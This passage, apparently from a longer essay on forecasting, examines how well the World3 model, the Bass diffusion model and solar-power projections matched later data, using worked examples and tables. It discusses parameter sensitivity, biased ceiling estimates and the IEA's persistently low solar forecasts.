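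Branderhorst warns that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking. In the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022), she writes that the data fit the scenarios closely "for now", because the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. She also calls the close fit a testament to the model's accuracy, but that doesn't follow, because data that fit four different futures are no evidence for any one of them.

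The rates of change are more informative than the levels because a turn would appear in them first. In all four runs, food per person had already begun to fall and the death rate had begun to rise. In the observed data, food per person was still rising when the series ended in 2013, and the death rate had not begun to rise.

Branderhorst also reran the comparison with the 1972 model, which is the fairest test because it was built without data from after about 1970. Industrial output per person in the standard run was still within about 12 per cent of the data, but it was growing at only 6 to 13 per cent of the observed rate. As with world population in the 1970s, the level was still close to the data after the growth rate had become inaccurate. Resources in the run were 27 to 45 per cent lower than real-world estimates.

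Turner's 2014 update found that the 1972 standard run was the best match on six variables and CT on three. About five years later, Branderhorst found that the standard run was the best match on three and CT on four.

### Moving the peak

In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) updated World3's parameters by refitting them for 1995 to 2012. According to Branderhorst, they found that the world had spent more on cutting pollution, growing food and providing services than BAU2 assumes, but they did not run their version forward to see whether it still produced a collapse.

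In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) used a computer to adjust the inputs of World3-03 repeatedly until its output fit recent data as closely as possible, and ran the model forward. The lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop urban land changed the most. The recalibrated model still showed a collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peaked higher and a few years later than before.

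That result provides little independent confirmation, because Nebel and colleagues changed the model's parameter values but kept its equations. If nearly every plausible set of values leads to a collapse, then a new set will too, whatever the recent data look like. The recalibration does add a new date, which can be checked against events.

Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, ran the model with the recalibrated values, and it projected a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. The slump did not occur, and world production of motor vehicles, which Warm used as a stand-in for industrial output, reached a second peak in 2025. He blames the pandemic for distorting the data used in the recalibration, and raised the initial stock of energy resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes to fit the curve to vehicle production. He then tried three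 different values for the stock and found that the vehicle data could not yet distinguish between them. He estimates that this will become possible between 2026 and 2028.

Warm's article is a guest post on a blog, and cars are a narrow measure of world industry, but his list of earlier runs shows the predicted peak in industrial output moving later. He puts it at 2010 in the 1972 book, about 2018 in the team's technical report, about 2020 in the version that Branderhorst used, 2023 in the recalibration and about now in his own run. (Readings of the old graphs vary, and an article on Resilience has industry starting to decline in the mid-2020s in the 1972 standard run.) Warm's last two dates look like the error that Sandberg and colleagues found in S-curves fitted too early, which tend to put the bend close to the present.

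### Small changes that remove the collapse

The strongest technical criticism came from two engineers, Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976). In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, they changed three parameters by 10 per cent each from 1975 onwards, and the model's population collapse disappeared. They raised the capital needed per unit of output and the share of output that people consume, and shortened the life of industrial capital.

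Such small changes matter so much because growth in World3 is a fairly small difference between two large flows, investment and wear, so modest errors in either can change the growth rate severalfold. In round figures close to the model's own, 300 units of capital produce 100 units of output a year. People consume 43, farming and services take 22, and the remaining 35 become new capital. If capital lasts 14 years, about 21 units wear out each year, so the stock grows by 14 units, or 4.5 per cent. After the three changes, investment falls to about 28 units and wear rises to 24. Growth drops to 1.4 per cent, and the economy takes far longer to use up its resources.

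The changes begin in 1975, so the altered model matches the original exactly until then. In the newspaper report that Creative Computing reprinted as *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), Meadows defends the model's numbers by saying that it fits the trends from 1900 to 1970. Both versions fit those trends equally well, so the fit can't be used to choose between them.

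Branderhorst replies that Turner later reran the same changes and still got overshoot and collapse. The broadest test supports her, at least on the general pattern. In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) ran World3 a million times, drawing every parameter at random from a range around its usual value. Population had a standard deviation of 43 per cent of the average, and in some runs it peaked above ten billion, about three billion more than in the standard run. But in most runs it rose and then fell. It grew slowly until 2100 in only two of the 100 runs they plotted.

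The timing and height of the peak are sensitive to errors in the parameters, but the overall pattern of rise and fall is fairly robust to them. Heath and colleagues admit that many of their parameter ranges were essentially arbitrary, because some parameters rested on one source or on intuition. They also assumed that errors in different parameters are unrelated. More importantly, they did not vary the equations, and as Sterman warned, what a model includes usually matters more than its parameter values.

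Economists attacked the equations. In 1973 William Nordhaus published "Measurement Without Data", a review aimed mainly at Forrester's World2. He complained that no relationship in the model came from "actual data or empirical studies", and argued that its gloomy results depended on leaving out continued technical progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. The complaint about data applies less well to World3, whose builders published their sources at length. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had examined equations one at a time and ignored the feedback between them.

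*Models of Doom* (1973), by a University of Sussex group that worked directly on World3, found that steady improvements of a per cent or two a year in finding and recycling resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The 1972 technology run had not tested this, because most of its improvements happen only once. If output grows at 4 per cent a year, the growth cancels a one-off cut of three quarters in pollution per unit of output after 35 years. An improvement of 4 per cent every year would offset that growth for as long as the improvement continued.

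The two sides mainly disagree about whether progress can compound like that for a century, in every sector at once and at a bearable cost. Fitting World3 to past totals cannot settle this. The modellers' later work gives the Sussex group some support, because in the 2004 version of CT, technology improves by up to 4 per cent a year and the collapse shrinks to a moderate decline. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that, under the team's design, every path based on continued growth leads to collapse, so the choice of scenarios partly determines the conclusion.

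Hayes gives a smaller example of how a model's structure can matter only in a crisis. World3 multiplies the effects of food, health services, crowding and pollution on life expectancy, and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects would have been just as natural. Data from a growing world can't show which rule is right, because the two could give similar results in ordinary times. But if health services vanish, only multiplication drives life expectancy to the 20-year minimum.

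### What would count against World3

The modellers' standard reply is that they never made a forecast. The first edition of the book, in 1972, already described its graphs as predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word" and as showing tendencies rather than values for particular years, so this reply was not an afterthought. The reply also answers critics who mock the book for getting the dates of shortages wrong.

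But by this reply, if errors in dates and levels don't count against World3, accurate ones can't count in its favour, and Turner's and Branderhorst's comparisons consist almost entirely of dates and levels. Supporters have also sometimes described World3 as a forecasting model. The Club of Rome published Branderhorst's results under the title *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) argues that World3 was an exploratory model which its authors presented, and their critics attacked, as a predictive one.

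A claim about tendencies can still be testable if it says what has to stay the same for the claim to apply, which measure of industry or welfare should fall, by how much, and by when. "Growth on a finite planet must end at some point" is untestable because it sets no deadline, and as Hayes notes, nobody needs 150 equations to believe it. A testable version might say that if investment and technical progress stay near their averages for 1900 to 1970, world industrial output will peak before 2050 and fall by at least a third within 30 years of the peak. The team could have published something like this in 1972 without predicting the exact year of any event.

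People who have to decide now can't wait until 2050, so it would be better to test the mechanism before the collapse is due. This is difficult for pollution, because even Branderhorst thinks World3 sets the damage per unit too low to represent climate change. Resources are more promising, because in the standard run the share of capital that goes into extraction has to start climbing from 5 per cent towards 60 per cent before industry declines. Turner calculated that, on his lower estimate of the world's fuel resources, the rise should become noticeable around 2030. If the share stays flat long after that while industry keeps growing, the standard run has the wrong mechanism, however well it matched the totals in 2000.

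## Consumer durables and the Bass model

Consumer goods give forecasters far more cases to learn from than World3, which models one world over a period that hasn't ended. Refrigerators, air conditioners, televisions and many other products have each spread from a few buyers to nearly everyone who was ever going to buy one, so researchers can try the same equation on many completed adoption curves. They have most often tried the Bass model, named after the marketing professor Frank Bass, which forecasts first purchases of a new durable good and leaves out replacements.

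### From one buyer's chances to a sales curve

Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time t. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that those who have not yet bought will do so at a yearly rate of

p + q·F(t)

Statisticians call this a hazard rate, the rate at which something happens among the people to whom it hasn't happened yet. The first term, p, covers adoption that is independent of other buyers, such as a purchase prompted by an advertisement. The second term covers imitation. It starts at zero and grows with the share of people who already own the product, and q sets the strength of this effect.

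Only the remaining share, 1 − F, can still buy for the first time, so

dF/dt = (p + q·F)(1 − F)

Multiplying by the ceiling M, the number of eventual buyers, gives sales. The first bracket contains the reinforcing loop, and the second is the balancing loop. When p is zero, the equation is logistic.

Suppose a market has one million households, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and we calculate sales in yearly steps. In the first year 3 per cent of households buy, which is 30,000. In the second year the hazard rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03, or 4.1 per cent, so about 40,000 of the remaining 970,000 buy. Annual sales keep rising until the shrinking number of non-owners outweighs the growing effect of imitation.

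The date of the peak follows from the equation. Multiplying out the brackets gives p + (q − p)F − qF², which is highest when F is ½ − p/(2q), a little under half. The equation's full solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

and F reaches that level at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With q = 0.38, sales peak after 6.2 years if p = 0.03 and after 9.3 years if p = 0.01. If q is smaller than p, sales are highest at launch. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, give blockbuster films as an example.

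A difference of two percentage points in p therefore moves the peak by three years, and early sales barely show which value is right. First-year sales of 30,000 fit p = 0.03 with a million eventual buyers as well as p = 0.01 with three million. Second-year sales are about 40,000 in the first case and 41,000 in the second. This is the two-ceiling problem of the logistic curve, made harder by an extra parameter.

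Lilien and colleagues list the model's main assumptions: the market never grows, imitation is equally strong throughout, everybody can meet everybody else, word of mouth is always favourable, and price and advertising have no effect. Later versions relax each of these, usually by adding parameters.

### The colour-television forecast

Bass tested the model on eleven durables and reported that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. The tests used historical data, so they were hindcasts. The article's reputation comes more from its one real forecast.

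US sales of colour television sets almost doubled each year, from roughly 0.7 million in 1963 to 1.35 million in 1964 and 2.5 million in 1965. Using these figures, Bass forecast that yearly sales would peak in 1968 at about 6.7 million and then fall.

The industry expected growth to continue. In *The Color Television Industry*, the analyst Ward (1966) projected 6.5 to 7 million sets for 1967 and thought yearly volume could rise further. Merchandising Week reported in January 1967 that the Electronic Industries Association predicted over 7 million. According to TIME's *The Spread of Color*, NBC expected another 6.5 million homes to acquire colour that year. By the time TIME published *Color TV Blue*, also in 1967, manufacturers had cut their estimate by a million, but the reduced estimate was still too high.

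The US International Trade Commission (USITC) counted 5.6 million sets produced or imported in 1967, 6.0 million in 1968, 6.1 million in 1969 and 5.2 million in 1970. A later USITC report, which uses shipments instead of production, puts the peak in 1968. Depending on the report, Bass either predicted the peak year correctly or missed it by one, and his figure for the peak was about 10 per cent too high. He used three numbers, while the industry had much more information and a lot of money at stake. In 2004 a special supplement to *Management Science* reprinted his article as one of the ten most important in the journal's first 50 years.

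Bass's article appeared in January 1969, after the predicted peak year had ended, so his claim to an out-of-sample success rests on an earlier working paper from Purdue University. *Comments on "A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables"* (2004) dates that paper to 1966, which is consistent with his data ending in 1965.

Anyone can come close to reproducing the forecast. In yearly steps, the model makes next year's sales a quadratic function of Y, the total sold so far:

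sales = pM + (q − p)Y − (q/M)Y²

Three unknowns and three years of data give one exact solution. The table extends that solution to 1970, alongside a straight line that adds 1.15 million sets every year, the same as the last yearly increase. The last column is USITC's count of production plus imports, and all figures are in millions of sets.

| Year | Bass model, solved from 1963–65 | Straight line | Actual |
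|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 1967 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 1968 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1969 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 1970 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 5.2 |

Up to 1968, the Bass model and the straight line do about equally well. Over all five years, the straight line has the smaller average error, 1.3 million sets against 1.8 million, but it misses the peak entirely. An exponential trend would have done much worse, forecasting about 16 million sets for 1968. Bass's main achievement was forecasting that growth would stop and roughly when.

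The rest of the curve is much less accurate. The solution limits total sales to about 26 million sets, a figure actual sales passed in 1969. Annual sales dipped in 1970, during a recession, then reached 6.8 million in 1971 and 8.8 million in 1973, according to the later USITC figures. Some of those sales were replacements and second sets, which the model does not cover. But few colour sets were old enough to need replacing by 1970, when the curve predicts sales of 0.7 million.

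The peak forecast was also partly luck, because a solution from three points is extremely sensitive to each of them. If 1965 sales had been 2.55 million instead of 2.5 million, the predicted peak would have been about 12 million. TIME gave the 1965 figure as 2.7 million. With that number, the Y² term changes sign, the ceiling disappears, and predicted sales go to infinity at a finite date, as population does in von Foerster's model.

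Imitation may not have driven the sales, either. In *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics* (1973), C. A. LaPadula, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, explained the same history without it. In LaPadula's model, a household's chance of buying depends on the price of the cheapest set relative to the household's means, and on the share of network programmes in colour. The fitted curve stays within 30 per cent of actual ownership from 1955 to 1971, a period in which ownership grew more than a thousandfold. LaPadula also tried adding contagion between neighbours, and found that it improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameters.

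LaPadula then refitted the model to data up to 1965 and ran it forward to 1971, and actual ownership stayed within the uncertainty bounds. This test was easier than Bass's because it used the actual prices, incomes and programming for the later years. Still, it shows that a quantity that rises over time, such as the share of programmes in colour, can replace q·F(t) in the equation. A good fit by the Bass model is therefore weak evidence that people were copying each other, and a forecaster who assumes they were may miss the effect of a price cut. When Philco-Ford offered a colour set for $299 in 1967, its first-half sales rose by 65 per cent while the rest of the industry slumped.

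### Ceilings that follow the data

A single forecast can be right or wrong by chance, so evidence from many products is better. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) provided it in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, starting from odd patterns in published work. Researchers who fitted the Bass model often estimated a ceiling close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of their data. As they added later years, the estimated ceiling tended to rise and the estimate of q tended to fall with it.

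Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to data on twelve innovations as each series grew longer. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent, q fell by about 10 per cent and p rose by about 15 per cent. The model treats the ceiling as a fixed property of the market, so the estimate should not rise systematically as data are added.

The estimates may have drifted because the markets really were growing, or because the model was wrong for these products. To check whether the estimation itself was at fault, they simulated data from a Bass curve with known parameters and added noise. The model was correct for these data by construction, but the estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. The bias was worse with noisier data, fewer data points, and series that stopped further below the ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing,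 the fit could put the ceiling and p each 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high.

For the earlier example, the table compares the true curve for a market of one million with the curve a forecaster would get by making all three errors at once.

| | True curve | Biased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| q | 0.38 | 0.494 |
| Ceiling | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Year of peak | 6.2 | 5.8 |
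| Yearly sales at peak | 111,000 | 109,000 |
| Yearly sales in year 10 | 63,000 | 40,000 |

A ceiling that is too low and an imitation rate that is too high almost cancel at the peak, so the forecast gets the peak's date and height nearly right. It goes wrong only afterwards, when predicted sales fall too fast and stop too soon. The colour-television solution failed in this way, although its errors were much larger. The good record on peaks that Bass reported for his eleven durables is therefore not evidence that the model's ceilings are accurate.

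Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can also run the other way. They simulated data from a more flexible curve, in which people differ in their inclination to buy, and reanalysed twelve real series. This curve includes the Bass curve as a special case, but it can also have a longer tail of late buyers or a longer slow start. Where the tail was longer than a Bass curve's, adding data made the Bass estimates of the ceiling and p fall and q rise. Where the slow start was longer, the ceiling and p rose and q fell, much as Van den Bulte and Lilien had seen.

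The direction of the error depends on the shape of the whole curve, most of which forecasters can't see early on. They therefore can't rely on a simple correction, such as raising every early estimate of the ceiling by a quarter, which would work only if every estimate were 20 per cent too low.

Ill-conditioning, the other half of Bemmaor and Lee's title, is the same problem as identifiability in practice. Better fitting methods help only partly. Bass used ordinary regression on the quadratic equation above. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, Schmittlein and Mahajan showed that maximum likelihood did better on eight innovations. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a 2004 result in which a genetic algorithm, which combines good parameter sets to find better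 ones, gave unbiased estimates from data that ended before the peak. A better search can keep the software from settling on a poor fit, but it can't determine which of two parameter sets is right when both fit equally well.

Researchers have repeatedly found that the model's estimates are unreliable until the data include the peak. Heeler and Hustad (1980) tried the model on durables in a range of countries and concluded that stable estimates took about ten years of data, including the peak. Srinivasan and Mason (1986), who introduced the nonlinear fitting method that became standard, also found that the peak was necessary. Bass himself, writing with Mahajan and Muller (1990), concluded that by the time there are enough observations for a reliable estimate, it is too late to use it for forecasting. Lilien and colleagues make the same point about companies, which have to commit their main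 investments before the estimates become reliable.

*Diffusion of New Products*, a 1995 article that Bass co-wrote, calls the model an empirical generalisation because its S-shaped pattern has recurred across many products, services and countries. That seems fair. But a forecaster can infer from the recurrence only that sales will probably bend, and needs other evidence to estimate when and at what level.

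### Whether a more flexible curve forecasts better

Bemmaor and Lee tested whether a more flexible model, which can fit lopsided curves, forecasts better than the Bass model one, two and three steps ahead. On data simulated from the flexible model, it beat the Bass model at every distance. On the real series, it was better one step ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's at two and three steps. Its parameters also changed more as new data came in, in some cases even on the data simulated from it. Van den Bulte and Lilien had found something similar in six innovations, where adding parameters to repair the model made the drift worse.

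In one of the broadest comparisons, Meade and Islam (1995) fitted 17 growth curves to 25 series on the spread of telephones. Simple curves, such as the logistic and the Gompertz (an S-curve that bends early and approaches its ceiling slowly), generally gave better forecasts than elaborate ones. Telephones spread steadily over decades, so the result may not apply to products with a short life. But it agrees with the other two studies, probably for the same reason. An extra parameter lets the curve follow the noise in the early data more closely, and the forecast then magnifies that noise.

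### Borrowing from other products

Alternatively, a forecaster can take p and q from earlier products whose adoption is complete. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, collected 213 applications from 15 articles and related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method. The worked example uses their averages, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. They also used Bayesian methods to combine these results with data on a new product, so the forecast relies mostly on the average at first and more on the new data as they accumulate.

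Averages hide a wide spread, however. The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give published means for p between 0.0007 and 0.03, and for q between 0.38 and 0.53. Depending on which of those a forecaster picks, the peak comes anywhere from 5 to 17 years after launch. So the method depends heavily on choosing a good analogue, and Lilien and colleagues admit that this comes down to judgement. (Forecasters of AI products face the same choice when they compare chatbots with the internet or the smartphone.)

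A product's incubation time, the time from development to launch, helps narrow the choice. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that durables with a long incubation had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding incubation time to a Bayesian forecast significantly improved it early in a product's life. Forecasters know the incubation time at launch, when most of the other data they would want isn't yet available.

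In *New Models from Old*, Lenk and Rao (1990) use a hierarchical Bayes method that treats each product's parameters as draws from a common distribution, estimated from earlier products. The method forecasts a new product's sales before launch by averaging over that distribution, then updates the forecast as sales data arrive. They contrast this with methods that give reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point.

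The best-known success of forecasting by analogy is satellite television. *DIRECTV* describes a Bass model forecast of five years of subscriptions, made in 1992, two years before the service launched. The parameters came partly from a survey of buying intentions and partly from similar products. The forecasters judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. It was out of sample, and harder than forecasting colour television because there were no sales data yet. But it is a single case, reported by the forecasters themselves, and companies rarely publish their bad forecasts.

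Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to estimate the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and to fit only p and q to sales. This should help, because early data determine the ceiling worst of the three parameters. But a reasonable estimate of the ceiling can still produce a bad forecast, as colour television shows. The ratings company Nielsen counted 54.9 million American households with a television in early 1967, and most of them eventually bought a colour set, so that would have been a sensible choice. Setting M to 54.9 million and matching p and q to the first two years of sales gives 2.56 million for 1965, within about 2 per cent of the figure Bass used. However, the same curve peaks in 1969 at over 13 million sets, more than twice the real number.

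So a much more accurate ceiling would have produced a much worse forecast of the peak. Bass's estimate was good because his ceiling, which was far too low, offset an early growth rate that could not last. Correcting only one of two errors that cancel usually makes a forecast worse, and the forecaster has no way to know this beforehand.

### How much pooling gains

Unlike analogy, pooling doesn't need any finished curves. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare part demand forecasting in every phase*, fitted one Bass curve to the incomplete demand histories of many products at once. They used 175 car parts from one manufacturer, each with nine years of monthly demand. They hid the later years and forecast the total remaining demand. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of actual demand.

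| Data used | Standard Bass model, one part at a time | Version for small counts, one part at a time | Pooled over 175 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 65 | 58 | 32 |
| 5 years | 53 | 52 | 25 |
| 6 years | 39 | 38 | 22 |

Pooling roughly halves the error and helps most when the history is short, but with four years of data it also made the bias worse. The pooled forecasts were 28 per cent too high on average, against 18 per cent for the standard Bass model and 14 per cent for the version for small counts. Goldsmith and Sachs also scaled the monthly errors against a naive method that repeats the previous month's demand, so that a score above 1 is worse than the naive method. With four years of data, the standard Bass model scored 1.30 and the pooled version 0.94. The naive method had an advantage because it forecast only one month ahead, while the Bass forecasts ran for five years, but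 the scores still give some idea of how unreliable forecasts from a single unfinished series can be.

Their simulations generated demand from known Bass curves, so that the pooled products could share the same parameters. For a curve with 1,000 expected sales and a peak in month 60, a forecast made at month 48 from a single series was wrong by 178 per cent on average. Pooling ten series cut this to 31 per cent, and pooling fifty cut it to 12 per cent. Without pooling, a forecast made a year after the peak was wrong by only 21 per cent.

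They then mixed curves of different shapes, which is closer to a forecaster's real position. With 60 months of data, pooling still improved the forecasts for four of the five curves. For the one that had peaked early, the error rose from 30 per cent to more than 70 per cent, because the pool pulled its forecast towards products that were still growing. For products with late peaks, a mixed pool did better than a pool of identical curves, because some of its members had already started to decline. Pooling helps most when the pool includes a product that has passed its peak.

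A manufacturer can pool data on thousands of gaskets and brackets that wear out in much the same way, but someone forecasting a new kind of technology may have only three or four possible comparisons, and reasonable people will disagree about whether any of them is similar enough to include.

### The products that failed

All of this borrowing draws on products that succeeded, because a product that vanished after a year leaves no diffusion curve to fit. Lilien and colleagues warn that past data would therefore produce a favourable forecast for any new product, and that little is known about how sales of failed products behave. They recommend building the chance of failure into the forecast.

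A forecast based on successful products is easy to adjust for the chance of failure. If similar products that succeeded found three million buyers each, and one launch in three fails, the expected number of buyers is two million. But the actual number will probably be near three million or near zero, and the failure rate is a guess when nobody has kept a record of the failures. Langrené and colleagues retell one of the standard examples of failure, the Dvorak keyboard of 1932. It was meant to be faster and more comfortable than the usual layout, but it never spread, even after computers had removed the mechanical reason for the usual layout. A Bass model made in 1932, with p and q borrowed from successful office equipment, would have predicted that most offices would use the Dvorak keyboard within a couple of decades.

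The same selection can enter a study unnoticed. To check the forecasts, Goldsmith and Sachs needed parts whose growth, maturity and decline all showed within the nine years, so they kept only those. Nobody can apply that filter in ordinary use, where some parts will still be growing after nine years and others will never have grown.

Even the choice of a curve's start date can depend on knowing that the product succeeded. Bass's colour-television data begin in 1963, but the first weekly network programme in colour went on the air in November 1953. On LaPadula's fitted curve, only about 0.5 per cent of American households owned a colour set at the beginning of 1960, and growth slowed markedly between 1959 and 1963. A forecaster in those years could reasonably have judged colour television a failure. Growth revived in 1963 and 1964, at about the time prices fell. Bass could start his curve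 in 1963 because he was writing in 1966 and knew that sales had taken off. His equation has no term for the price cuts that came with the revival, so a forecaster in 1960 could not have used it to work out when the curve should start.

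## Solar power and forecasts that were too low

For about twenty years, the best-known forecasters of solar power expected yearly installations to level off, but installations kept rising. Von Foerster made the opposite mistake when he expected population growth to speed up, and it slowed down. The world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2009. By the end of 2025, it had around 2,800 GW, more than of any other electricity-generating technology, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

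### The loop between cost and deployment

Solar power has a reinforcing loop. Each installed panel gives manufacturers experience and helps pay for bigger factories. Both make later panels cheaper, so more people want them.

Wright's law describes the first half of this loop. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who noticed in the 1930s that aircraft became cheaper in a regular way as factories built more of them. Under the law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles:

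C = C₀·(X/X₀)^(−b)

C is the cost, X is cumulative output, C₀ and X₀ are their starting values, and b sets how strongly experience lowers cost. If cost falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, which is close to the usual estimates for solar panels, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.32. After two doublings the cost is 64 per cent of its starting level, and after ten it is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

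Each doubling of cumulative output takes as much new production as everything made before it, so cost falls at a steady yearly rate only while output grows exponentially. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the energy supplied by solar power grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for 30 years. At that pace output doubles every 1.9 years, so a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling amounts to about 11 per cent a year. They report that cost actually fell by roughly 10 per cent a year.

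### Twenty years of flat lines

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the World Energy Outlook every year, and policymakers around the world rely on it. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar forecasts in each edition with what happened next. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes his finding that the IEA had assumed in every Outlook since 2002 that the solar market would hardly grow, or would even shrink. The table covers four editions and gives additions in GW a year.

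| Edition | Projected yearly additions | Actual yearly additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 10 on average to 2030 | 17 in 2010, 51 in 2015 |
| 2018 | about 90, with growth resuming later | 97 in 2017, 605 in 2025 |
| 2023 | 500 in 2030 | about 540 in 2024 |
| 2025 | 540 to 650 to 2035, depending on the scenario | 605 in 2025 |

The first row comes from a projection of about 244 GW of total capacity in 2030, a level the world reached in 2016. The 2018 figure, from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), is lower than what the world installed the year before. Each new edition started from a higher point but again showed a nearly flat line.

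The IEA defended its solar projections in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 edition of the Outlook. The Outlook's main scenario is a projection based on policies that governments have already stated, and the agency had made that condition clear in advance. The IEA argued that policy had driven growth so far, and that the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW of additions a year. It also argued that falling costs alone would not be enough, since yearly additions of onshore wind had dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though wind was still getting cheaper. Without more ambitious policies, it said, the solar market "may stagnate or decline".

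This is a reasonable defence, but the condition doesn't explain most of the error. The agency also had a scenario with much stronger climate policy, in which the same five regions would install about 120 GW a year by 2030. In 2025 China, the European Union and India together installed nearly 490 GW. Greenpeace had good reason to be optimistic, but it also published projections that were too low, as Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* describes. The agency's shorter-range market reports, which it does call forecasts, were too low as well. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reports that the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 per cent within six months.

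Holding policy targets fixed also removes part of the feedback loop. In 2008, China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020. By the end of 2016 the target was 105 GW, and officials were later discussing 210 GW or more. The agency itself called this a virtuous cycle of policy support and falling costs. If cheaper panels lead governments to raise their targets, a scenario that holds the targets fixed will project too little solar power even if everything else in it is right.

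Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, found a further inconsistency. The Outlook had additions staying near 100 GW a year for two decades, but if policy had produced a decade of growth, keeping the same policy should presumably produce more. Those additions would also make panels cheaper, which should increase demand. Adding 100 GW a year to the roughly 400 GW of 2017 would multiply capacity sixfold in 20 years, and if the cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity, this would cut it by 44 per cent.

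### The exponential that the agency rejected

The IEA's article included a calculation meant to show that exponential growth was implausible. Yearly additions had grown by 27 per cent a year for five years. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The table continues this calculation and compares it with the industry association SolarPower Europe's counts, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). All figures are in GW.

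| Year | 27% yearly growth from 97 GW in 2017 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 320 | 244 |
| 2023 | 407 | 452 |
| 2024 | 517 | 595 |
| 2025 | 656 | 664 |

The trend that the agency thought absurd was almost exactly right for 2025, eight years later. The IEA's own count for that year is lower, at 605 GW, which would make the trend about 8 per cent too high. A straight-line forecast would have been far too low. Additions rose by about 11 GW a year between 2010 and 2017, and continuing that rise gives under 190 GW for 2025.

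But the exponential only does this well from a lucky starting point. It was about 30 per cent too high in 2022, and it will probably be far too high for 2026, when it gives 834 GW. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall to 612 GW that year, the first yearly fall in over two decades, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. BloombergNEF, a research firm which counts installations differently, expects a smaller drop, from 655 to 649 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*. Growth in yearly installations had already slowed from 85 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025.

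Most of the expected fall comes from one policy change, which growth curves don't account for. China ended fixed prices for new solar projects in June 2025, and developers rushed to finish before the deadline. Carbon Brief's *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* puts Chinese additions at 93 GW in May of that year and 14 GW in June.

The IEA's medium-term forecast again shows flat annual solar additions. It expects 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The forecast may well be right this time, but that would be little evidence that the method had improved, because a forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right.

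### A ceiling smaller than one year's installations

Forecasts made by fitting curves, with no assumptions about policy, could also be badly wrong. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to solar and wind capacity up to 2015. For solar, they estimated a ceiling of 314 to 397 GW and an inflection point in 2013 or 2014. Adding industry forecasts for the next few years to the data raised the ceiling to between 665 and 851 GW. For wind and solar together, they expected growth to stop at 1,600 to 1,800 GW around 2030.

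World solar capacity reached about 400 GW by the end of 2017, roughly a year after the article appeared online. Capacity is now seven to nine times the estimated ceiling, and the world installs more than that ceiling every year.

Hansen and colleagues justified their method by observing that the percentage growth rate had dropped markedly after 2010, as a logistic curve requires. They also suggested a plausible mechanism. Solar panels all produce at the same time of day, so each new one lowers the midday price of electricity and makes the next investment less profitable. The IEA made much the same argument. This balancing loop is real, but the capacity data couldn't show how strong it would be.

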